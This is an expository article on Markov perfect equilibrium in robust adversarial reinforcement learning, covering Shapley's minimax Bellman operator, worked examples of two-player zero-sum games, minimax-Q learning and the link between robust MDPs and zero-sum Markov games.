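# Markov Perfect Equilibrium in Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning: What the Interpretation Means and Where It Fails

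## What is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and what is adversarial training?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward how to act over time. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains two agents. The protagonist learns a task such as walking, while the adversary learns to disturb the protagonist and gains exactly what the protagonist loses. The aim is a protagonist that still performs well when friction, mass or other conditions differ from those in the training simulator. Researchers often describe the outcome as an equilibrium of a game, meaning a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The precise concept is the Markov perfect equilibrium, which economists developed in the 1980s to study competition between firms.

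### One agent

The usual model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend on the past only through the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every time step, with action probabilities that depend only on the current state.

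The discounted return is the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ of the rewards along the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The value function $V^\pi$ gives, for each state $s$, the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. The best achievable values, $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

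$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the transition rule and $R$ is the reward. The value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the solution is a fixed point, meaning that substituting it into the right-hand side gives back the same function.

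*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, which ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. For the middle cell, the equation is $V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V(M)$, so $V(M) = 0.8/0.82 = 0.9756$. The same calculation gives 0.8566 for the left-hand cell, which is one step further from the reward. The best policy moves right from both cells. An agent that starts in the middle and follows this policy never visits the left-hand cell, but the calculation still gives the best action there, which will matter once there is an opponent.

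### A second player

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a Markov decision process with more than one player. All players see the state and choose actions at the same time, and their joint choice determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A two-player Markov game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's.

One of Garrido-Merchán's examples has two states, 0 and 1, and play switches between them at every step whatever anybody does. In state 0 the protagonist wins 1 if the two players pick the same option and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1 the protagonist's rewards are these:

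| | Adversary picks first option | Adversary picks second option |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist picks first option | 0 | 3 |
| Protagonist picks second option | 2 | −1 |

Suppose that in both states the protagonist picks its first option with probability 0.8 and the adversary picks its first with probability 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the protagonist's expected return from state 0 is 6.71, but this depends on the adversary playing badly. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the other players. Finding one is a single-agent problem, because an opponent with a fixed stationary policy is part of the environment for the player facing it. Against this protagonist, the adversary's best response is to pick its second option in state 0 and its first in state 1, which lowers the protagonist's return from state 0 to −1.26. This is the worst-case value of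 the protagonist's policy, the return it obtains against the most harmful adversary the game allows.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. In this game, the protagonist can choose its action by tossing a fair coin in both states. Its expected reward is then 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 whatever the adversary does, which gives an expected return of 4.74 starting from state 0. The adversary can prevent the protagonist from getting more by tossing a fair coin in state 0 and picking its first option with probability 2/3 in state 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, which is also called a saddle point in a zero-sum game.

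The equilibrium protagonist randomizes and earns 4.74 against every adversary, while the exploitable protagonist earned 6.71 against the weak adversary and −1.26 against another. Robustness in the game-theoretic sense guarantees a minimum return, but it can lower the return against weak adversaries.

### "Markov" and "perfect"

A Markov perfect equilibrium adds two requirements to Nash equilibrium, one for each adjective.

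"Markov" restricts what policies may depend on. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988), two firms take turns choosing an action, such as a level of capacity, and each choice binds the firm for two periods. When a firm's turn comes, the only part of the past that still affects anyone's profits is the action its rival is currently committed to, so Maskin and Tirole let each firm react only to that action. A firm cannot, for instance, punish its rival for an aggressive move that no longer affects profits. Threats of that kind sustain many of the equilibria in the older theory of repeated games.

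In the duopoly it is easy to see what the state should be. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) shows how to derive it for games in general. The method sorts the possible histories of play into groups. Two histories may share a group only if a player would rank its future options the same way after either, provided the other players also ignore the difference. The coarsest such grouping defines the payoff-relevant state. The paper treats independence from calendar time as a further restriction, which is natural in games that look the same from every date onward. Reinforcement learning normally imposes both restrictions by using stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the date, and whoever wrote the simulator chooses the state. If that person left out something payoff-relevant, a policy can be Markov in the simulator's state without being Markov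 in the economists' sense.

"Perfect" concerns where the equilibrium has to hold. A Nash equilibrium from one starting state only requires that no player could do better from there. Perfection requires it from every state, including those that play never reaches. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, put the whole definition in one line. A profile of stationary policies $\pi$ is a Markov perfect equilibrium if

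$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{\tilde\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s, \text{ every player } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \tilde\pi_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. The alternatives here are themselves stationary, which might look like a loophole: perhaps a player could gain by using its memory. It could not. As Maskin and Tirole showed for their duopoly, if a rival ignores everything but the payoff-relevant history, a firm can do just as well by ignoring it too.

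The words "for every state" matter in the following small game. A robot starts at a fork, where it can stop, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, or walk on to a ledge for no immediate reward. On the ledge, the robot either braces or leans while the adversary either pushes or waits, and then the game ends. Bracing earns 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Leaning earns 1 if the adversary waits and 0 if it pushes. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.9.

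Suppose the robot's policy is to stop at the fork and to lean if it is ever on the ledge, and the adversary's policy is to push it there. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when play starts at the fork. The robot gets 1 by stopping, and the most it could get by walking on is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The adversary cannot gain by changing its policy either, because the robot never reaches the ledge. But the pair is not Markov perfect, because a robot on the ledge gets 0 by leaning and would get 0.5 by bracing. No return measured from the fork would reveal this mistake. It shows only if something outside the game, such as a different starting position, puts the robot on the ledge, and people want robust policies to handle that kind of event.

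Stochastic games are older than the term "Markov perfect equilibrium". Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game, and proved that it has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Shapley's version had two players with opposed interests and finitely many states and actions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, it also had some chance of ending at every step instead of a discount factor. This has the same effect as discounting. If a game continues with probability 0.9 after each step, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.35 of its full value because play may end before then. Accounts of the term "Markov perfect equilibrium" usually start with the 1988 papers, but it appeared in print a year earlier in Maskin and Tirole (1987), *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly,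 III*, which refers to a 1982 paper of theirs for the fuller motivation.

### Planning for the worst, and training against it

So far the transition rule has been known. A robust Markov decision process drops that assumption. The planner knows only that the true rule lies in some uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. In the simplest version the set lists the admissible probabilities separately for each state and action, and the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

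$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Worst-case planning can reverse a decision. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an agent has two actions, each leading to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The first action reaches the good state with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the second with probability exactly 0.7. At the midpoint of the range, 0.75, the first action is worth 6.75 after discounting and the second 6.3, so an ordinary planner takes the first. A robust planner assumes 0.6, values the first action at 5.4, and takes the second. More data about the first action's average performance would not settle which planner is right, because one maximizes value under the estimated probability and the other under the worst possible one. The minimum in the equation looks like the move of an opponent who picks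 the transition probabilities, but the problem has no opponent, and the minimum reflects only uncertainty about those probabilities.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains one neural network, the protagonist, to do a task while a second, the adversary, learns to disrupt it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they noted that errors in a simulator can be treated as extra forces. If the ground has more friction than the simulator assumed, for example, the effect resembles a force at the feet against the direction of motion. They could not list every way a simulator might be wrong, so they trained the adversary to find harmful forces. It pushes on both feet in their two-legged walking task and on the pendulum in their pendulum task. They framed the contest as a zero-sum Markov game and trained the two networks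 in turns. The designer sets how hard the adversary may push. At zero strength the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and an adversary with unreasonable strength can always stop the protagonist from doing its task, so the hoped-for guarantee is relative to the limit the designer chose. Morimoto and Doya developed an earlier form of the idea in 2005, and Garrido-Merchán groups their work with that of Pinto and colleagues as training against a learned disturbance agent.

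### Existence, computation and the trained network

Calling the result of such training an equilibrium can mean that the game has an equilibrium, that the training procedure finds it, or that the network produced by a particular run plays it. These claims need different evidence, but papers often don't distinguish between them.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends only on the game, not on whether anyone has computed it. Shapley proved that one exists in every finite, discounted, zero-sum game, and Deng and colleagues credit Fink with extending the result to any number of players with arbitrary payoffs. These theorems do not automatically cover Pinto and colleagues' robots, whose positions and forces vary continuously, so a reader should check which theorem applies.

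A Markov perfect equilibrium can be hard to compute even when it is certain to exist. Deng and colleagues proved that computing an approximate one in a general game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no known method is fast on every instance, and "complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Exact methods can solve zero-sum games far more easily when the rules are known and the states are few enough to list, but this does not automatically apply to two neural networks taking turns to improve by trial and error. Pinto and colleagues describe repeating such a procedure "until convergence", but they do not prove that it will converge.

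A network's training record is weak evidence of whether it plays an equilibrium policy. In the two-state game above, a policy with a worst-case value of −1.26 would have logged returns of 6.71 against the weak adversary. The training objective can also leave errors unpenalised. Pinto and colleagues have the protagonist maximise its expected total reward averaged over a distribution of starting states, so states never reached from those starts have no weight in the objective. The ledge was such a state, but Markov perfection requires equilibrium play there too.

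## Why does a fixed point of the minimax Bellman equation give an equilibrium?

Shapley's 1953 proof that an equilibrium exists also gives a method for computing one. The proof breaks a game of unlimited length into one-step games, one for each state. It covers two-player zero-sum Markov games in which both players see the current state, there are finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.

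### The stage game and Shapley's operator

Suppose someone supplies a guess $V$ of what each state is worth to the protagonist. Choosing actions in a state $s$ then becomes a one-step game, the stage game, whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

$$G_s[V](a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

Here $a$ is the protagonist's action, $b$ is the adversary's, $r$ is the expected immediate reward and $T$ is the transition rule. With finitely many actions, the payoffs form a matrix $M$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every such matrix game has a value:

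$$\mathrm{val}(M) = \max_x \min_y \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,M(a,b)\,y(b) = \min_y \max_x \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,M(a,b)\,y(b)$$

The mixes $x$ and $y$ are the players' action probabilities. The protagonist has a mix that earns at least $\mathrm{val}(M)$ on average whatever the adversary does, and the adversary has a mix that limits the protagonist to at most $\mathrm{val}(M)$ on average whatever the protagonist does. Two such mixes form a saddle point of the matrix game.

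Shapley's operator $\Phi$ takes a guess $V$ and replaces the number at each state with the value of that state's stage game:

$$(\Phi V)(s) = \mathrm{val}\bigl(G_s[V]\bigr)$$

The minimax Bellman equation is $V = \Phi V$. If the adversary has only one action, the value of each stage game is a maximum, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

A solution of the minimax Bellman equation assigns each state a value that is consistent with the values of the states that can follow it. It is not obvious that either player can secure these values over the whole game, and without discounting, sometimes a player cannot.

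### There is exactly one fixed point

The first step concerns matrix games alone. Take two matrices $M$ and $N$ of the same size whose entries differ by at most $d$, and let the protagonist play in $N$ the mix that is optimal for $M$. Every entry of $N$ is at least the matching entry of $M$ minus $d$, so this mix earns at least $\mathrm{val}(M) - d$ against any adversary. Hence $\mathrm{val}(N) \ge \mathrm{val}(M) - d$. The same argument with the matrices exchanged gives the other half of

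$$|\mathrm{val}(M) - \mathrm{val}(N)| \le \max_{a,b} |M(a,b) - N(a,b)|$$

In words, the value of a matrix game never moves by more than the largest change in any entry.

Now take two guesses $V$ and $W$, and write $\|V - W\|$ for their largest difference at any state. Their stage games at $s$ have the same rewards and differ only in the discounted value of the next state. The average of $V$ over the possible next states differs from the average of $W$ by at most $\|V - W\|$, so the entries of the two matrices differ by at most $\gamma \|V - W\|$. The inequality for matrix games then gives

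$$\|\Phi V - \Phi W\| \le \gamma\,\|V - W\|$$

An operator that brings any two guesses closer together in this way is called a contraction, and it cannot have two different fixed points. If $V$ and $W$ were both fixed, applying $\Phi$ would leave the distance between them unchanged. But applying $\Phi$ must also shrink that distance by the factor $\gamma$, so the distance is zero and $V = W$.

Applying $\Phi$ repeatedly shows that a fixed point exists. From any starting guess, each round changes the values by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the previous round did. The changes therefore have a finite sum, and the guesses converge to a limit $V^*$ with $\Phi(V^*) = V^*$. This procedure is value iteration, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

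### From the fixed point to an equilibrium

At each state, pick a saddle point of the stage game $G_s[V^*]$. Let the stationary policy $\pi^*$ play the protagonist's half of it and $\sigma^*$ the adversary's half. Suppose that the protagonist follows $\pi^*$ while the adversary does anything at all, even using its memory of past play. In the starting state $s_0$, the protagonist's mix guarantees the value of the stage game, so

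$$V^*(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1)\bigr]$$

The same holds in $s_1$ and in every later state. Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives, after $n$ steps,

$$V^*(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1}\bigr] + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s_n)\bigr]$$

The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, because $V^*$ is bounded and $\gamma^n$ goes to zero. The remaining terms give the expected discounted return, so $\pi^*$ earns at least $V^*(s_0)$ against every adversary. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that no protagonist earns more than $V^*(s_0)$ against $\sigma^*$. The return when the players use $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$ is therefore exactly $V^*(s_0)$, and neither player can gain by deviating. The starting state was arbitrary, so this is true from every state, including those that play never reaches, and the pair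 is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium.

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) describes an optimal strategy as playing an optimal mixed action in the current stage game, then playing optimally in the game that remains. The proof does not assume that the deviating player uses a stationary policy, so memory does not help either side. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, consider only stationary policies for this reason, and also bound the loss when $V$ satisfies the equation only approximately. The result depends on the players observing the current state. *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) gives this as the reason stationary policies are enough and credits the point to Shapley.

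### From an equilibrium back to the fixed point

Conversely, every Markov perfect equilibrium has $V^*$ as its value. Let $(\pi, \sigma)$ be such an equilibrium and let $V$ be the return it gives the protagonist from each state. We claim that $\pi(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ form a saddle point of $G_s[V]$ at every state $s$.

Suppose that at some state $s$ the protagonist could get more than $V(s)$ in the stage game by switching to another mix $x$ while the adversary kept playing $\sigma(s)$. Define a new stationary policy that plays $x$ in $s$ and copies $\pi$ elsewhere. Playing this policy against $\sigma$ for one step, then receiving the value $V$ of the next state, is worth at least $V$ at every state and strictly more at $s$. Chaining these inequalities as before shows that the new policy's return from $s$ against $\sigma$ is strictly higher than $V(s)$. This contradicts the assumption that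 $(\pi,\sigma)$ is an equilibrium from every state. By the same reasoning, the adversary has no profitable switch either. So $(\pi(s),\sigma(s))$ is a saddle point of the stage game at every state $s$, the value of that game is $V(s)$, and $V = \Phi V$. Since $\Phi$ has only one fixed point, $V = V^*$.

The Markov perfect equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs of stationary policies that play a saddle point of $G_s[V^*]$ at every state. The policies in the earlier example of the robot at the fork don't meet this condition. They give the ledge a value of 0, but the stage game there has value 0.5, so the Bellman equation holds at the fork and fails at the ledge.

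### The two-state game, solved

The example is again the two-state game from Garrido-Merchán, with $\gamma = 0.9$. State 0 is matching pennies, with the protagonist wanting the two choices to match. In state 1, the protagonist receives 0 or 3 for its first option and 2 or −1 for its second, depending on the adversary's choice.

The state switches at every step whatever the players do, so future rewards add the same constant to every entry of a stage game. This raises the value of the game by that constant but doesn't change the optimal mixed strategies, so we only need to solve the two reward matrices.

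Matching pennies has value 0, and both players toss a fair coin. In state 1, suppose the protagonist picks its first option with probability $p$. It earns $2 - 2p$ on average if the adversary picks its first option and $4p - 1$ if the adversary picks its second. The smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at $p = 1/2$, and both are then 1. The adversary holds the protagonist to 1 by picking its first option with probability 2/3. The minimax Bellman equation becomes

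$$V(0) = 0 + 0.9\,V(1), \qquad V(1) = 1 + 0.9\,V(0)$$

with the solution $V(0) = 0.9/0.19 = 4.737$ and $V(1) = 1/0.19 = 5.263$. As a check, the stage game in state 1 at these values has the entries 4.263 and 7.263 in its first row and 6.263 and 3.263 in its second. Its value is 5.263, as the equation requires.

Value iteration reaches the same numbers without any algebra. Starting from zero, it gives:

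| Round | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.263 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.737 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1 | 4.263 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1.810 | 3.837 |
| 4 | 1.629 | 1.810 | 3.453 |
| 5 | 1.629 | 2.466 | 3.108 |
| 10 | 3.085 | 3.428 | 1.835 |
| 50 | 4.712 | 5.236 | 0.027 |

The error falls by exactly 10% per round, the slowest rate possible under the theorem at this discount factor. But the policies are correct from the first round because the constants do not affect them.

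The protagonist needs to randomize. Its best deterministic policy picks the first option in state 1 and either option in state 0. If the adversary knows this policy, it wins every round of matching pennies and concedes nothing in state 1, so the protagonist's return from state 0 falls to −5.26.

### When actions decide what comes next

Usually the players' actions do affect the next state, and then the optimal mixes depend on the values. One of Renault's examples is a small game whose payoffs fit the following story. A robot wants to cross a plank, and the adversary has a single shove. At each step the robot waits or crosses while the adversary holds or shoves. Crossing earns 1 if the adversary holds and 0 if it shoves, and the game ends. If the robot waits while the adversary shoves, the shove is wasted and the robot collects its 1. If the robot waits and the adversary holds, they face the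 same choice one step later. Writing $v$ for the value, and again using a discount factor of 0.9, the stage game is:

| | Adversary holds | Adversary shoves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | $0.9v$ | 1 |
| Robot crosses | 1 | 0 |

The value of this matrix is $1/(2 - 0.9v)$, so the fixed point solves $v = 1/(2 - 0.9v)$, which gives $v = 0.760$. At equilibrium the robot waits with probability 0.76 at each step and crosses with probability 0.24. Value iteration from zero gives 0.5, 0.645, 0.705 and 0.732 in its first four rounds, and the policy changes along with the value. In the first round the robot waits or crosses with equal probability, because the value of another chance to cross is still zero.

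The game also shows why the proof works one state at a time. Von Neumann's theorem needs a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, note that the value of a Markov game is generally not linear in the probabilities of whole policies, so the theorem generally can't be applied to them directly. Against an adversary that always holds, a robot that always crosses earns 1 and a robot that always waits earns 0. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the two would earn 0.5 if the value were linear, but it earns 0.91 because each time it waits it gets another toss. Within a single stage game the payoff is linear, and Shapley's proof uses the theorem only there.

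Discounting is needed too. With $\gamma = 1$ the equation becomes $v = 1/(2 - v)$, whose only solution is $v = 1$. The robot's only optimal strategy in the stage game is then to wait with probability 1. A robot that always waits earns 0 against an adversary that always holds, even though the fixed point is 1, because the leftover term $\gamma^n V^*(s_n)$ in the proof no longer vanishes. A robot that crosses with probability 0.01 at each step secures at least 0.99, and smaller positive probabilities secure more, but no policy secures 1. Littman observed in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that in many undiscounted games it is best to postpone risky actions indefinitely.

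Without discounting, a player may need memory even in a game whose value is the same at every discount factor. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, has value 1/2 at every discount factor. Yet Renault reports that no stationary policy guarantees the maximizing player any fixed positive average payoff in all sufficiently long games. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the player can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 with a strategy that tracks the opponent's past play.

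### Unique values, interchangeable policies

The theorem guarantees that $V^*$ is unique, but not that the policies are. On the ledge in the earlier example, bracing earns 0.5 and leaning earns 1 minus the probability of a push. Any adversary that pushes with probability at least 1/2 limits the robot to 0.5. The game therefore has infinitely many Markov perfect equilibria, all with the same value, and the robot braces in all of them.

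Multiple equilibria do little harm in a zero-sum game, because their policies can be interchanged. Suppose two computations produce the equilibria $(\pi_1, \sigma_1)$ and $(\pi_2, \sigma_2)$. By the converse, all four policies play optimal mixes in the stage games at the same $V^*$. In a matrix game, an optimal mix for the protagonist guarantees at least the game's value, and an optimal mix for the adversary concedes at most that value, so any such pair forms a saddle point. Hence $(\pi_1, \sigma_2)$ is also a Markov perfect equilibrium, and an equilibrium protagonist keeps its guarantee against an adversary from a different computation. Outside zero-sum games, interchanging policies can fail. For example, two approaching drivers can pass safely if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, but not if each follows a different rule.

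### A best response to the equilibrium adversary can be fragile

The equilibrium protagonist plays a best response to the equilibrium adversary, but not every best response to that adversary is robust. In matching pennies, every policy earns 0 on average against an adversary that picks heads or tails with equal probability, so every policy is a best response, but only the policy that also picks with equal probability earns 0 on average against every adversary.

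The gap can be as large as the game allows. In the two-state game, one possible protagonist always picks its first option in state 0 and its second in state 1. Against the equilibrium adversary it earns 4.74 from state 0, exactly as much as the equilibrium protagonist. Against an adversary that always picks its second option, it loses 1 at every step, for a return of −10, the lowest possible in this game.

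This happens because the equilibrium adversary limits the protagonist's return to the value of the game by making the protagonist's options equally good. A learner trained against a frozen copy of this adversary therefore gets the same average return from every policy, so nothing in training favors the robust one. Finding the robust policy requires maximizing the worst-case return instead.

The equilibrium policy is always a best response to the equilibrium adversary, so if there is only one best response, it must be the equilibrium policy. A fixed stationary adversary leaves the protagonist with a single-agent problem, which always has a deterministic solution. So in any game where the protagonist must randomize to be robust, there is more than one best response to the equilibrium adversary, and at least one is deterministic and therefore not robust.

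Bai and colleagues found that learning a best response can be harder than learning an equilibrium. Their algorithms learn an approximate equilibrium from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. But they proved that learning a best response to an unknown opponent that may use memory is, in the worst case, as hard as a standard problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

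### Minimax-Q: learning the fixed point from play

Value iteration needs the rewards and the transition probabilities. In 1994 Littman introduced minimax-Q, which replaces them with samples from play. The learner keeps a table $Q(s,a,b)$ of estimated stage-game entries. Suppose that in state $s$ the players choose $a$ and $b$, the reward is $r$ and the next state is $s'$. The learner then makes two updates:

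$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s')\bigr], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathrm{val}\bigl(Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one sample moves the estimate. The second update solves a matrix game by linear programming, which also gives the learner's current mixed strategy for that state. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because likely next states appear more often in the samples.

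Minimax-Q differs from Q-learning, the standard single-agent method, which takes a maximum over the learner's own actions and ignores the opponent's. Suppose every estimate in the two-state game starts at 1 and the learning rate is 1. On the first visit to state 1, the protagonist picks its first option, the adversary picks its second, and the reward is 3. The estimate for that pair of actions becomes $3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 3.9$. Q-learning would now value state 1 at 3.9, but minimax-Q keeps the value at 1 because the adversary could have picked its first option, for which the estimates are still 1 whatever the protagonist does.

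Littman's paper does not prove that minimax-Q converges. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, stated a general theorem that covers it, and Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published the full analysis. The difficulty is that the algorithm changes one entry at a time, using noisy samples and outdated values for the other states. Their theorem shows that these complications do no harm if three conditions hold:

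- The learner updates every combination of state and actions infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each combination shrink, but slowly enough that they add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.
- The operation that turns a table of estimates into a value never magnifies differences between tables. For minimax-Q this is the inequality for matrix games proved above.

The first condition ensures perfection. A robot that always stops at the fork would never learn about the ledge, so the learner has to keep exploring. The training opponent need not be strong, but it must keep trying all its actions.

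Littman tested the method on a simplified two-player soccer game on a grid of twenty squares. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, each for a million steps. All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then matched them against a hand-written policy. Finally, he froze each one and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it.

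| Method | Training opponent | Wins against hand-written policy | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy with the best record against the hand-written opponent did not win a single game against its challenger. Littman attributes this largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies did much better, winning 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers. But the game is symmetric, and an equilibrium policy would have broken even against any challenger, so a million steps had not been enough to reach the fixed point. The challengers were imperfect learners, so the true worst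 case of the minimax-Q policies may have been even lower.

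## When is planning for the worst case the same as playing against an opponent?

The adversary in Shapley's theorem is a player with a list of actions, whereas a robust planner faces only an uncertainty set. The minimum in the planner's Bellman equation still looks like an opponent's move. For two common shapes of uncertainty set, the planning problem is equivalent to a zero-sum Markov game, with the same value and the same optimal stationary policies for the protagonist. The shape of the set determines whether the adversary in that game knows the protagonist's action when it moves.

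Satia and Lave pointed out the resemblance in 1973. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) counts their paper as the first on robust planning of this kind and describes both constructions in detail. Garrido-Merchán credits the theory behind them to Iyengar (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

### Independent choices

Write $P(s,a)$ for one row of a transition rule $P$, meaning its distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. An uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is state-rectangular if it is a product over states,

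$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_s,$$

where each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ is a bundle containing one row for every action at $s$. There is a simple test for this. Take any two rules in the set and build a new one by copying the first rule's rows at some states and the second rule's rows at the others. If the new rule always belongs to the set, the set is state-rectangular. If the same is true when one copies single rows, so that $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa}$, the set is state-action-rectangular.

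Policies are already rectangular, since the action probabilities at one state place no limit on those at another. Grand-Clément identifies rectangularity with the standard assumption in Markov games that each player chooses independently at every state. Rectangularity lets us treat the choice of a transition rule as a policy for the adversary. When the protagonist's stationary policy is fixed, finding the most harmful rule is a Markov decision process in which the adversary is the agent and picks a bundle from $\mathcal{P}_s$ whenever play is in $s$. Like any such process, it has a single solution that is best from every starting state. Non-rectangular sets lack this structure and need separate treatment.

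A shared budget shows the difference between state-rectangular and state-action-rectangular sets. Suppose that each of two actions at a state succeeds with probability 0.8, and that the adversary may lower these probabilities by a total of 0.4. If every state has its own budget, the set is state-rectangular but not state-action-rectangular, because lowering one action's probability leaves less of the budget for the other. Badger and colleagues use sets of this kind, limiting the total distance between the admissible and estimated rows at each state.

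If the protagonist always takes the first action, the adversary uses its whole budget against that action, and the probability of success falls to 0.4. If the protagonist tosses a fair coin to choose its action, every way of using the budget lowers its chance of success by 0.2 on average, so it succeeds with probability 0.6. But if the adversary could see how the coin landed before acting, it would use the whole budget against the chosen action, and the probability would be 0.4 again.

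### An adversary that sees the action

A state-action-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the players take turns. In state $s$, the protagonist picks an action $a$. Play moves to an intermediate state $(s,a)$, where the adversary picks a row from $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. The environment draws the next state from that row, and the protagonist then receives its reward. Each original step now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move must be $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.949 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Dividing the rewards by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ keeps the total return unchanged.

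Only one player acts in each state of this game, so the minimax Bellman equation reduces to a minimum at $(s,a)$ and a maximum at $s$. Combining the two gives exactly the robust Bellman equation when each state and action has its own set of admissible probabilities. The protagonist maximizes over finitely many actions, so it has a deterministic optimal policy.

The adversary moves second, but it would lose nothing by announcing its replies before play begins. Grand-Clément observes that it could write down in advance its reply to every action at every state. This list is a transition rule, and it belongs to the uncertainty set because the set allows a free choice for each row. In Garrido-Merchán's example of an action whose success probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the list has 0.6 for that action whether or not the protagonist ever takes it. The argument doesn't need the set to be convex,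 meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, so it also works when there are only finitely many possible rows.

### An adversary that moves at the same time

When the set is only state-rectangular, the adversary has to choose a whole bundle of rows at $s$ before it knows which row the protagonist's action will bring into play. This corresponds to a simultaneous move. Writing $x$ for the protagonist's action probabilities, the equation becomes

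$$V(s) = \max_{x} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The payoff is linear in $x$ and linear in $P$. If $\mathcal{P}_s$ is convex and compact (bounded and including its boundary), then Sion's extension of von Neumann's theorem guarantees a saddle point. The rest of Shapley's argument still holds. The operator on the right is a contraction, and playing a saddle point of the stage game at every state gives an equilibrium from every state. The adversary's strategy in this equilibrium is a single transition rule.

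If $\mathcal{P}_s$ has flat sides and finitely many corners, the connection is even more direct. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that a finite action set for the adversary can then represent the uncertainty. Each action is a corner of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and the adversary can produce every other point of $\mathcal{P}_s$ by mixing actions. The result is a finite Markov game of the kind Shapley studied.

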